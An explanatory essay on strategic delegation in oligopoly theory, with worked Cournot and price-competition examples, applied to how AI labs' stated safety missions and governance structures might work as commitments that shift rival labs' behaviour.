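# Stated missions and welfare objectives as strategic commitments, from oligopoly theory to AI labs

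## How a stated objective can act as a commitment

In game theory and the economics of oligopoly (markets with only a few firms), strategic delegation means that an owner gives a manager a goal different from the owner's own in order to change what rival firms do. A carmaker's shareholders, for instance, may care only about profit but pay their chief executive for market share. Rivals who see the contract expect a tougher competitor and may pull back, which can leave the shareholders with more profit than if they had told the chief executive to maximise profit. The goal then works as a commitment, which is a step taken in advance that changes what a player will later want or be able to do, and that others can rely on.

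Two leading AI companies, or labs, declare goals other than profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states in *Our structure* that its mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, states in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that its mission is to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and transformative AI means AI powerful enough to remake economies and societies. Both missions are safety missions in a broad sense, because each lab aims to make advanced AI go well for society and ranks that aim alongside or above profit.

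The first question is whether such a mission binds the lab that states it, because rivals have little reason to adjust to a goal they expect the lab to abandon. If it does bind the lab, the second question is whether it moves rival labs in the desired direction.

### Gaining by giving a decision away

The basic argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). Schelling (1980) treats delegation as a move in a game, like a threat or an offer. For example, a business that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency can no longer hear its debtors' pleas. He then gives a small numerical example in which Column chooses between two options and Row responds by choosing between two of its own. A third person, the agent, has no say at the start but receives a payoff that depends on what the other two do.

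| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is i** | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
| **The answer is ii** | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

Suppose Row keeps the decision. Row would answer I with i, because 5 is better than 0, and would answer II with ii, because 1 is better than 0. Column can work this out and picks II, which gives Column 5 instead of 3 and leaves Row with 1.

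Now suppose Row lets the agent choose for him and cannot reverse that decision. The agent earns more from i whatever Column does, so the agent will choose i. Column therefore chooses between 3 and 2 and picks I, which gives Row 5. Even if Row had to pay the agent's 2 out of his own winnings, he would keep 3, compared with the 1 he got by deciding for himself.

If Row had only announced that he would always answer i, Column would have ignored him, because Row would have gained by breaking his word after Column picked II. The agent has no such incentive. But Row loses the benefit of using an agent if he can reclaim the decision after Column picks II, or if Column never learns that the agent is in charge.

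*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had already distinguished two ways an agent can produce this effect. One relies on instructions that the agent cannot change and that the other side can see. Schelling's example is a house buyer whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The other way relies on the agent's own incentives. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in future accidents.

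AI labs have both kinds of tool. A corporate charter resembles the board's instructions, while a chief executive who cares more about safety than the shareholders do resembles the insurance company. The first commitment can fail if someone amends the charter, and the second can fail if someone replaces the chief executive or changes that person's mind.

### Choosing objectives first and competing second

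A player's best reply is the choice that serves that player best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. John Nash proposed equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution for games, as Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

Economists study delegation in competing firms as a two-stage game. In the simple version in *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz 2005), each owner wants profit and first chooses a manager's incentives. The managers, whose contracts are public, then choose how much to produce, each maximising his or her own pay. As a real example, Ritz quotes a 2004 shareholder document in which the General Motors pay committee tied bonuses partly to market share.

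A mission statement can take the place of the pay contract. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, model two firms, *i* and *j*. Firm *i* takes an action *t*ᵢ, which equals 1 if the firm adopts a clean technology and 0 if it keeps the old one. Its profit πᵢ depends on both firms' actions. Its mission adds a weight θᵢ to the clean choice, so that in the second stage the firm maximises

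vᵢ = πᵢ(tᵢ, tⱼ) + θᵢtᵢ.

A weight of zero describes an ordinary profit-maximiser. In the first stage the shareholders choose the weight, and they judge it by profit alone:

choose θᵢ to maximise πᵢ( tᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ), tⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ) ).

The second expression omits the mission term because the shareholders in the model do not value clean technology for its own sake. The weight matters to them only because it changes what the two firms do. The strategic effect comes through tⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ), because the rival's action depends partly on θᵢ, which the rival did not choose.

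Economists solve such a game backwards, because an owner cannot tell whether a goal is worth setting until she knows how the firms will compete under it. The analyst first finds the second-stage equilibrium for every possible pair of goals, then works out which goal each owner would pick. This method also rules out bluffs, because the analyst assumes that managers will take only actions they will want to take when the time comes, just as Column expected only answers that Row would really give. The result is called a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium.

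An owner who wants profit can have reason to give the manager another goal if doing so changes what a rival does. A small move away from the profit-maximising output directly reduces the firm's profit very little. If the move also leads the rival to change its output, the effect on the owner's profit can be much larger. In Ritz's equations, the owner's reason to depart from plain profit depends on the slope of the rival manager's best reply, meaning how far the rival moves when the firm moves. Where that slope is zero, the owner does best to leave the manager with profit as the goal. Similarly, a lab's mission could transform the lab's own conduct and still have no strategic effect if its rivals' best choices do not depend on what the lab does.

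The direction of the rival's response matters as much as its size. Choices are strategic substitutes when an increase by one firm lowers the rival's best reply. If one of two bakers at a village market brings extra loaves, the price of bread falls and the other does best to bake fewer. Choices are strategic complements when an increase by one firm raises the rival's best reply. If one of two petrol stations facing each other across a road raises its price, the other does best to raise its own.

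Anthropic is betting that safety is a strategic complement, meaning that when one lab does more, its rivals do more too. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it lists among its values a "race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems, and says it wants to drive others to raise their standards. That could happen if customers come to expect every lab to match the testing that one lab does. But a lab that holds back a model for more testing also leaves customers unserved, and a rival may hurry to serve them. Safety testing could therefore be a complement while speed of release is a substitute, so a single mission could push rivals both to test more and to release sooner.

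### Commitments, signals, promises and cheap talk

In everyday speech, "commitment" can mean almost any serious statement of intent. Game theorists need finer distinctions, and Schelling's example of a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but hopes to pay $16,000 illustrates them.

If the buyer tells the seller that $16,000 is his limit, that is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. If he rents elsewhere for six months while he haggles, he sends a signal that he is not desperate for the house, because a desperate buyer would not have waited. But waiting does not stop him from paying more tomorrow. If he gives the seller his word that he will bring $16,000 on Friday, he makes a promise, which he may break. If he signs an enforceable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, he makes a commitment. The bet changes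 what he will want to do on Friday, and the seller can inspect it.

A lab can do all of the following at once. Its chief executive can praise safety in a speech. It can fund safety research that a company indifferent to safety would not, from which rivals learn something about the lab's current leaders but little about their successors. It can publish a policy on when it will delay a model, and it can give outsiders the power to dismiss its directors.

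The wording of a statement does not settle which of these it is. Schelling argued in the bargaining essay that a public declaration can bind the speaker if retreating would cause an intolerable loss of reputation and others would be sure to find out. The method fails when the outcome is hard to observe. He later set out similar requirements for promises, which need someone able to detect a breach and someone able to punish it. Breaches of a safety mission are hard to detect. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that a company's public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than its profits.

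Commitments also vary in strength. In another of Schelling's examples, a player attaches a penalty to an option that will later tempt him, and the temptation is worth 2. A penalty of 3 binds him, but a penalty of 1 only leaves him worse off, because everyone can see that he will take the tempting option anyway and accept the penalty. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point about AI companies to ABC News, saying that the real test comes if and when the public benefit becomes costly. A lab that has kept to its mission when doing so cost little has shown little about how it would act with a large share of its revenue at stake.

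Albuquerque and Cabral accept that their results depend on firms being able to commit to a goal, and that many sceptics regard mission statements as pure cheap talk. They reply that the statements are too prominent to be empty, and that firms can back them up by hiring directors and chief executives with a reputation for caring about the goal. Their point about hiring is stronger, because hiring such people lets those with different incentives make the decisions, as Row did. Prominence makes a breach easier to see but doesn't penalize the firm for it. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force.

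### Owners and managers in an AI lab

In the textbook case, one person owns the firm and hires another to run it. In an AI lab, the founders, investors and board correspond roughly to the owner because they decide what the company is for. The chief executive, charter and published policies correspond to the manager because they apply that purpose to daily decisions. A charter can fill this role, though it isn't literally a manager, because fixed instructions can have the same effect as an agent whose incentives differ from the owner's.

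The fit is loose, most obviously because some of the same people set the goal and pursue it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. Such a company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, are to hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. One of them, Dario Amodei, is also chief executive and a director, so he helps to set the goal, pursues it and sits on the board that judges the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders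 and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the people who gave the decision to the Trust can take it back, though none of them can do so alone.

OpenAI has a similar overlap. Under the structure it announced in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so they largely oversee themselves.

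OpenAI and Anthropic also don't have a single owner with a single aim. When OpenAI completed that restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Anthropic took on public shareholders in November 2026, when it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many of these owners presumably want profit, as the owners in the models do.

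The models can account for some of this. Ritz points out that the roles can also be reversed, with a manager proposing a goal to the capital market and shareholders choosing among the proposals. That is closer to how Anthropic began, since the founders wrote the mission and investors decided whether to invest. However, the two versions are equivalent in his model only because he assumes that owners hold all the bargaining power, and founders who keep 50.1% of the votes retain a good deal of that power.

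A harder mismatch concerns the owner's motive. In Albuquerque and Cabral's model, shareholders adopt a mission because it raises profit, whereas the founders of a lab may hold the mission for its own sake. Anthropic describes its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that position to others. An owner with this motive would judge a mission by whether it made rivals more careful or more reckless, rather than by its effect on the lab's profit.

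## How the goal set for a manager changes a rival's output

Schelling's argument was about any player who hands a choice to an agent. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied it to companies and concluded that when firms affect one another's profits, those that aim at profit do not always earn the most. His example is a monopolist, firm B, that faces a possible entrant, firm A. A profits from entering only if B does not fight. B would earn more by accepting A's entry than by fighting it, so A expects no fight and enters. But if B's owners have appointed a manager who would rather fight than lose market share, A stays out and B keeps its monopoly.

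Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, studied what incentives the owners of firms that already compete would give their managers when rival owners are choosing incentives too. In models of this kind, a manager's pay typically depends on sales as well as profit. Putting weight on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, works in much the same way and is closer to a mission statement.

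### Two firms that seek only profit

The firms sell an identical product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, the gap between price and unit cost is 90 − q₁ − q₂, and firm 1's profit is

π₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

The two managers choose their outputs at the same time, and the price settles wherever buyers will take everything. Economists call this Cournot competition, or quantity competition. A manager who wants profit keeps adding units until one more would add nothing. In calculus, the derivative of profit with respect to output is then zero, which gives the first-order condition

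90 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0.

Firm 1's best reply is therefore q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. For every unit firm 2 adds, firm 1 does best to cut half a unit, so outputs are strategic substitutes. The same holds for firm 2, and both firms are playing their best replies only when each makes 30 units. The price is then 40, each firm earns 900, and consumer surplus is half the square of total output, or 1,800.

Suppose firm 1 made 31 units instead. If firm 2 stayed at 30, firm 1's profit would fall to 899. But if firm 2 knew in advance that firm 1 would make 31, it would make 29.5, and firm 1 would earn 914.50. Merely announcing 31 would fail, as Row's announcement would have with Column, because a profit-seeking manager who expected firm 2 to make 29.5 would make only 30.25.

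### One owner adds a weight on consumer surplus

Now let firm 1's owner tell her manager to maximise profit plus a fraction θ₁ of consumer surplus. This is the objective function, meaning the quantity a decision-maker tries to maximise, that Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, use:

V₁ = π₁ + θ₁(q₁ + q₂)²/2.

As with Schelling's two kinds of agent, the commitment can come from a charter or from a manager with known preferences. The manager's first-order condition becomes

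90 − 2q₁ − q₂ + θ₁(q₁ + q₂) = 0.

The new term gives the manager an extra reason to produce. One more unit lowers the price by 1 on everything both firms sell, so buyers gain an amount equal to total output, and the manager counts a fraction θ₁ of that gain. He will therefore produce more than a profit-seeker would, whatever firm 2 produces. If firm 2 can see the new goal and expects it to last, it will produce less.

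The owner still cares only about profit. She chooses θ₁ so that a slightly larger weight would neither raise nor lower π₁:

(90 − 2q₁ − q₂) × (change in q₁) − q₁ × (change in q₂) = 0.

The bracket is what firm 1 gains or loses by producing more while firm 2's output stays fixed. The other term is what firm 1 gains when firm 2 produces less, because each unit firm 2 cuts raises the price by 1 on all of firm 1's sales. With no weight, both firms produce 30 and the bracket is zero, so the owner gains by adding some weight. She should keep adding weight until the direct loss equals the gain from firm 2's lower output.

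Since firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit that firm 1 adds, the owner's condition becomes 90 − 2q₁ − q₂ + q₁/2 = 0. Together with firm 2's best reply, this gives q₁ = 45 and q₂ = 22.5. Substituting those outputs into the manager's condition gives θ₁ = 1/3, the weight that makes him choose 45. The price falls to 32.50. Firm 1 earns 1,012.50, which is 112.50 more than before, and firm 2 earns 506.25.

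A firm would make the same 45 units if it could choose its output first and let its rival respond. Economists call such a firm a Stackelberg leader. Here the managers still choose at the same moment, and the owner obtains the leader's profit only because she chose the goal beforehand. Hamada, in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms*, reports the same result for a firm that chooses its own weight on consumer surplus while its rival maximises profit. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility, a firm's social and environmental activities beyond what the law requires.)

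The weight raises profit only if it is moderate. At a weight of 1/2, the manager makes 54 units and earns 972, more than the original 900. At 2/3, he makes about 64 units and earns only 826. An owner who wants profit would therefore not hire the manager who cares most about consumers.

### When both owners do it

Firm 2's owner can reason in the same way. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm work out each owner's best weight for any weight that the other owner might choose. With two firms it is

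θ₁ = (1 − θ₂)²/(3 − θ₂).

If the rival's weight is zero, the formula gives a best weight of 1/3, as before. As the rival's weight rises, the best weight falls, so the weights are strategic substitutes, like the outputs. Each owner's weight is the best response to the other's when both equal (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.22. Each firm then makes about 35.1 units, the price is about 29.70, and each earns about 693.

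Both owners earn less than the 900 they would have earned if both had told their managers to maximize profit. The profits below, with firm 1's first in each cell, show why neither owner can recover the loss by switching back to that goal on their own.

| | Firm 2 seeks only profit | Firm 2 has a weight of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 seeks only profit** | 900, 900 | 639, 997 |
| **Firm 1 has a weight of 0.22** | 997, 639 | 693, 693 |

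Each firm earns more with the weight than without it, whatever the other does. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because both earn less when both use the weight than when neither does. Buyers' surplus rises from 1,800 to about 2,469, a gain larger than the two firms' combined loss.

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the example of the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the least developed countries and based its incentives on sales volume instead of profit. Its medicines became much cheaper there. The company hoped for a larger market share, but other drug makers followed its strategy and competition became fiercer. This fits the model well, although a drug company may also want to sell cheap medicine in poor countries for charitable reasons, and one case is not enough to separate that motive from the strategic one.

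Broader evidence is inconclusive. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships* (Hino and Zennyo, 2015) cites a survey of 109 analyses of social responsibility and financial performance. Of these, 54 found a positive relationship, 7 found a negative one, 28 found no significant one, and 20 had mixed findings. An average over these analyses is a poor test of the model, which predicts that a firm gains when it acts alone but loses once its rivals do the same.

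The incentive weakens as the number of competitors grows. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formula for any number of identical firms, the weight each owner chooses falls from about 0.22 with two firms to 0.20 with three and 0.09 with ten. With very many firms it disappears, because no single firm can influence the others much. Strategic missions of this kind therefore matter mainly in markets with few competitors, such as frontier AI today.

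Some firms can avoid the dilemma. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, study owners who hire managers who overestimate how distinctive their product is and therefore also produce more. If one firm's product is clearly better and the two are close substitutes, the better firm can gain even though both owners delegate. For example, if buyers value the better product 10% more, and a unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price 90% as much as a unit of its own, their formulas imply that the better firm's profit rises by about 5% and the other's falls by about a third. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, find that owners may also avoid the dilemma by leaving profit as the goal when managers bargain over their contracts instead of accepting whatever the owner offers.

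### Why the choice of goal matters

A bonus on sales can have the same effect as a weight on consumer surplus. If only firm 1's owner delegates, she can pay her manager on profit plus a bonus of 22.50 for each unit sold. The manager then makes 45 units, firm 2 makes 22.5, and the profits are the same as with the weight of 1/3. They match because in both cases the owner picks the most profitable point for her firm on firm 2's unchanged best-reply curve.

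The two goals lead to different results when both owners delegate. With sales bonuses, each owner settles on 18 per unit, and each firm makes 36 units and earns 648, compared with about 693 when the managers' goals include consumer surplus. The difference comes from how a manager reacts when the rival expands. A manager with a sales bonus still cuts half a unit for every unit the rival adds. A manager with a weight of 0.22 on consumer surplus cuts only about 0.44 of a unit, because part of his goal depends on total output, which his cuts would reduce. When the rival's manager cuts less, an owner gains less from making his own manager expand, so both owners push output up less.

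The distortion goes in the same direction in either case. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms compete on quantity, an owner rewards her manager for an extra unit of output by more than the unit adds to the firm's profit. They also find that owners depart less from rewarding profit alone when they are unsure what costs will be, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

### A goal that serves consumers can reduce competition

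Consumers gain in these examples because the number of firms stays fixed. In the longer run, lower profits may drive some firms out. Planer-Friedrich (2020) describes such a case in *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility*, whose chapters on oligopoly she wrote with Sahm, and it can be applied to the running example. If every firm must also pay a fixed cost of 300 and all firms seek only profit, the market can support four firms. Together they make 72 units, and each has 24 left after the fixed cost. If owners instead choose weights on consumer surplus, the market can support only two firms. Together they make about 70.3 units, and each has about 393 left after the fixed cost. Buyers are slightly worse off than with four profit-seeking firms, but total welfare is higher because only two firms pay the fixed cost instead of four.

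A monopolist can use the same device to keep a newcomer out, much as in Vickers's story. Suppose entering the market costs 337.50 and the incumbent can fix its goal before the entrant decides. If the incumbent chooses a weight of 1/2, the entrant's best response is to choose a weight of 0.1, sell 22.5 units at 15 above cost, and earn 337.50. That only just covers the cost of entry, so the entrant has no reason to enter. The incumbent then makes 60 units and earns 1,800, which is less than the 2,025 an unthreatened monopolist would earn but more than the maximum of about 787 it could earn if it let the entrant in.

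In this case buyers get 60 units, the same amount two profit-seeking firms would have sold them. If entry costs more than 337.50, the incumbent can keep the newcomer out with a smaller weight. At entry costs between 337.50 and 900, buyers get less than two profit-seeking firms would have sold. Above 1,012.50, nobody would enter even without a weight, so the monopolist has no strategic use for one. Planer-Friedrich makes the testable prediction that established firms will show more social responsibility than newcomers.

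### The reversal under price competition

These results depend on the firms competing in quantities. If they set prices and sell identical products, they undercut each other until the price is 10 and neither makes a profit. To study price competition in which firms still make some profit, economists assume that the products differ, so that a firm with a slightly higher price keeps some of its customers.

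*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) uses a simple version of such a market. Suppose each firm has no production costs and sells 60 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. If both managers maximize profit, each charges 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

Suppose firm 1 cuts its price to 38, as a manager who cared about consumers might. If firm 2 stayed at 40, firm 1 would earn 1,596. But firm 2's best reply is to cut its price to 39.50, so firm 1 earns only 1,586.50. If firm 1 instead charges 42, firm 2 does best to raise its price to 40.50, and firm 1 earns 1,606.50. Prices are strategic complements, so firm 1 gains if its rival knows in advance that it will charge a high price. Its owner therefore wants a manager who is less eager for sales than a profit-seeker.

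Under price competition, a weight on consumer surplus leads the manager to set a lower price, when the owner would profit from a higher one. Planer-Friedrich proves that both owners therefore choose a weight of zero, however similar their products are. This result assumes that buyers do not care how responsibly a firm behaves. If some buyers will pay more for responsibly made goods, a firm can set its product apart by behaving responsibly, which may soften competition and make the mission profitable.

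The weight on sales in a manager's contract can be negative, because an owner can penalise sales as well as reward them. Fershtman and Judd find that under price competition owners pay managers less for an extra unit than it adds to profit. In the example with prices of 40, each owner would deduct about 5.50 from her manager's pay for each unit sold. Both prices would rise to about 43.60 and both profits to about 1,666. Sklivas finds that, compared with ordinary profit-seeking, delegation brings firms that compete in quantities closer to perfect competition and firms that compete in prices closer to collusion.

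Miller and Pazgal qualify this by letting owners tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit as well as to the firm's own. Under quantity competition, owners make their managers hostile to the rival, and in the example each manager subtracts a fifth of the rival's profit from his own firm's. Under price competition, owners make their managers friendly to the rival, and each manager adds a third of the rival's profit to his own firm's. In both cases the price is 45 and each firm earns a profit of 1,687.50. Without delegation, the price would have been 48 under quantity competition and 40 under price competition. Owners with enough control over incentives can thus remove the difference in outcomes between the two kinds of competition.

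They also show that how a firm should push its manager depends on whether the rival's manager sets a price or a quantity, not on what its own manager sets. That makes the theory hard to apply to AI labs, which post prices for access to their models but also order computing capacity well in advance. A lab that declared a mission to serve users at low prices might lead a rival to plan less capacity, or it might start a price war.

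### A weight on total welfare

In these models, total welfare is consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms, including rivals. OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity is closer to total welfare than to consumer surplus, because humanity includes rivals' shareholders.

Hino and Zennyo compare the two goals. Their managers maximise an average of profit and the social goal, with a weight of α on the social goal and 1 − α on profit. For a manager with a welfare goal in the running example, the first-order condition is

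90 − q₁ − q₂ − (1 − α₁)q₁ = 0.

The last term is why a profit-seeking manager limits output, since each extra unit lowers the price on everything he already sells. A welfare-minded manager gives this loss less weight because customers gain what the firm loses on those units. The manager is an ordinary profit-seeker if α₁ = 0, but if α₁ = 1 he ignores the loss and keeps producing until the price falls to 10, the cost of a unit.

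If only one owner adopts a welfare goal, she does best with a weight of 1/2, and her firm again makes 45 units against its rival's 22.5 and earns a profit of 1,012.50. When both owners choose, the best reply to a rival's weight of α₂ is 1/(2 − α₂), which is larger than α₂ whenever α₂ is below 1. The best reply to 1/2 is 2/3, the best reply to 2/3 is 3/4, and so on. The only equilibrium is a weight of 1 for both. The firms then make 90 units between them, the price is 10 and neither makes any profit, which is the outcome of perfect competition even though both owners care only about money.

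Weights on consumer surplus do not escalate in this way. A manager who cares about consumer surplus is reluctant to cut output when the rival expands, which discourages the rival's owner from expanding further. A manager who cares about total welfare cuts output more readily, because welfare does not depend on which firm supplies a unit when both have the same costs. With a weight of 1/2 on welfare, he cuts two-thirds of a unit for each unit the rival adds, and with a weight of 1 he cuts a whole unit. The rival's owner therefore gains more from expanding when the manager puts more weight on welfare.

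| Goals in the running example | Outputs | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seek only profit | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 | 1,800 |
| Firm 1 alone puts 1/3 on consumer surplus | 45 and 22.5 | 32.50 | 1,012.50 and 506.25 | 2,278 |
| Both put 0.22 on consumer surplus | 35.1 each | 29.70 | 693 each | 2,469 |
| Both pay a sales bonus of 18 per unit | 36 each | 28 | 648 each | 2,592 |
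| Both maximise total welfare | 90 in total | 10 | 0 each | 4,050 |

The order in which owners choose their goals also matters. With weights on consumer surplus, the owner who chooses first picks a large weight, the other picks a small one, and the first earns more. With weights on welfare, Hino and Zennyo find that the second owner earns more. The first owner expects the second to exceed any weight she picks, so she picks zero. The second then picks 1/2 and earns 1,012.50, twice as much as the first. On this account, a profit-minded founder should hesitate to be the first in an industry to adopt a welfare mission, but should be glad to adopt one after a rival has committed to profit.

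### Owners who want welfare for its own sake

The owners discussed so far use social goals to make money. Other owners, perhaps including a lab's founders, want the social goal itself, and economics offers a close parallel in the state-owned company. A mixed oligopoly is a market with few firms, in which at least one pursues welfare and the others pursue profit. A government that wants welfare often should not tell its firm to maximise it.

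In the running example, the state's firm would take over the market. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) explains that if all firms have the same constant unit cost, a welfare-maximising firm expands until the price equals that cost. A private firm still selling at that price would make no profit and would gain by cutting its output to raise the price. The only consistent outcome is that the state's firm produces all 90 units and private firms produce none. Poyago-Theotoky calls this rather unsatisfactory as a model of mixed markets, and economists usually assume instead that costs rise as a firm produces more.

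Suppose a firm's first unit costs about 10 and each further unit costs 1 more than the last, while demand stays as before. The state's firm faces three private firms. If it maximises welfare, it makes about 25.7 units and each private firm makes about 12.9. The state's firm then spends about 35.70 on its last unit, while a private firm could make one more for about 22.90, so shifting some production to the private firms would lower the cost of the same total output. If the state's firm seeks profit instead, each of the four firms makes 15 units. Buyers get 60 units instead of about 64.3, but total welfare rises slightly, from about 3,141 to 3,150, because the savings from splitting production evenly outweigh the loss from lower output.

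*Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) compares a state firm that maximises welfare with one that maximises profit. It shows that, with enough private competitors, welfare is higher when the state firm maximises profit. With only one private rival, welfare in the example is higher under the welfare goal (about 2,592) than under the profit goal (about 2,531).

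A government can also set a goal between these two extremes. Barros (1995), in *Incentive schemes as strategic variables*, considers one public and one private firm whose owners know less than their managers. He shows that the government can raise welfare by paying the public manager on a mixture of profit and sales revenue, and that it should not privatise the firm. The example shows why a mixture can help. The table gives total welfare when the private firms maximise profit.

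| Goal of the state's firm | One private rival | Three private rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise welfare | 2,592 | 3,141 |
| Maximise profit | 2,531 | 3,150 |
| Profit plus the best bonus per unit sold | 2,604 | 3,164 |

With one private rival, the best bonus is about 26 per unit. The state's firm then makes about 32.1 units, compared with 36 under the welfare goal and 22.5 under the profit goal. Making slightly fewer than 36 units leads the private firm to make more, and it can make those units at lower cost. A manager who maximised welfare could not influence the rival this way, because he takes its output as given and produces until his last unit costs as much as buyers will pay for it. The government chooses the goal earlier, when it can still influence the rival's output.

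The finding that a profit goal can beat a welfare goal depends on the firms choosing their outputs at the same time. Capuano and De Feo (2009) use De Fraja and Delbono's result as an example of how policy advice in this literature depends on the kind of competition economists assume. A state firm that committed to its output before its rivals chose theirs would never do worse than a profit-seeker, because it could pick the profit-seeker's output if that were best.

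The conclusions become more fragile when private owners also use incentives. *Strategic Delegation and Semipublic Firms* cites an earlier result that a less efficient public firm does not hire a manager if the private firms do. The paper then finds that both sides hire managers if the state owns only part of its firm and all firms are equally efficient. *The Distributive Role of Managerial Incentives in a Mixed Duopoly* also studies a partly public firm, and finds that the private firm's incentives shift output and profit to that rival and may leave total output and welfare unchanged. These differences come from details of ownership and efficiency that outsiders would struggle to measure in a real company.

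If the founders of an AI lab sincerely want society to benefit, the instruction that expresses that aim most directly may not be the one that best achieves it, because rivals will respond to the instruction. The founders would need to know how rivals respond before they could choose a better one.

In quantity competition, every goal that gained its owner an advantage led the manager to produce more than a profit-seeker would, and the rival produced less in response. Even the state's firm, with its mixed goal, made 32.1 units, compared with 22.5 for a profit-seeker. A safety mission that leads a lab to hold back instead gives a rival that competes on quantity reason to produce more.

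## What models predict when one lab commits to restraint

Unlike a weight on consumer surplus, a safety mission usually leads a lab to do less than a profit-seeker would, for instance by testing a model for longer or training its successor more slowly. If a rival's best reply is to do more, the lab loses business and the rival offsets part of its restraint. If the rival's best reply is to slow down as well, the mission produces more restraint than the lab could on its own.

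### How restraint changes total speed

Let r be the change in rivals' combined speed for each unit by which one lab changes its own. For every unit the lab slows down, total speed falls by

1 + r.

Suppose the lab cuts its speed by 10, and let r be the change in rivals' combined speed for each unit change in the lab's speed. If r is −0.5, speeds are strategic substitutes, so rivals add 5 and the total falls by only 5. If r is +0.5, speeds are strategic complements, so rivals cut 5 and the total falls by 15. If r is −1, rivals add 10 and the total stays the same, and if r is below −1, they add more than 10 and the total rises.

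The earlier example of two firms making 30 units each can also illustrate the commercial cost of restraint, with output now representing speed. If firm 1 commits to 20 units, firm 2 raises its output to 35, and total output falls from 60 to 55. Firm 1's profit falls from 900 to 700, half because it makes fewer units and half because firm 2 expands. Firm 2's profit rises from 900 to 1,225.

The rule is exact only when rivals respond at a constant rate, and it matters only if the danger depends on the labs' combined speed. If the danger depends mainly on the fastest lab, combined speed can fall without reducing the danger.

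### What a safety-minded owner should ask of the manager

Suppose the owner cares about profit but also counts a cost of w for each unit of total speed. Each unit of rival speed costs her firm b in profit. She tells her manager to maximise profit minus a penalty of m for each unit of the firm's own speed. The best penalty is

m = w(1 + r) + rb.

The manager speeds up until one more unit of speed would add exactly m to profit. That unit also changes the rival's speed by r, so total speed rises by 1 + r. The owner counts the rise in total speed as a loss of w(1 + r) and loses another rb from the rival's change in speed. She has no reason to change the penalty when m equals the sum of these two losses.

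The term w(1 + r) is the safety effect. If only this effect mattered, an owner should give the manager half her own concern about speed when r is −0.5, and one and a half times her concern when r is +0.5. The manager's concern should equal hers only if rivals do not respond (r = 0).

The term rb is the commercial effect. It gives the owner a further reason to choose a less cautious manager if rivals respond to restraint by speeding up, and a more cautious one if they respond by slowing down. For an owner who cares only about profit, w is zero and only rb remains, which is the reason for delegation in the ordinary oligopoly models.

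In the running example, r is −0.5. The table shows three instructions that an owner with w = 40 might give. Her payoff is her firm's profit minus 40 for each unit of total output.

| Penalty in the manager's goal | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total | Firm 1's profit | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, the owner's own concern | 3.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 144 | −1,722 |
| 0, plain profit | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | −1,500 |
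| 7.5, the best penalty | 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 812.50 | −1,487.50 |

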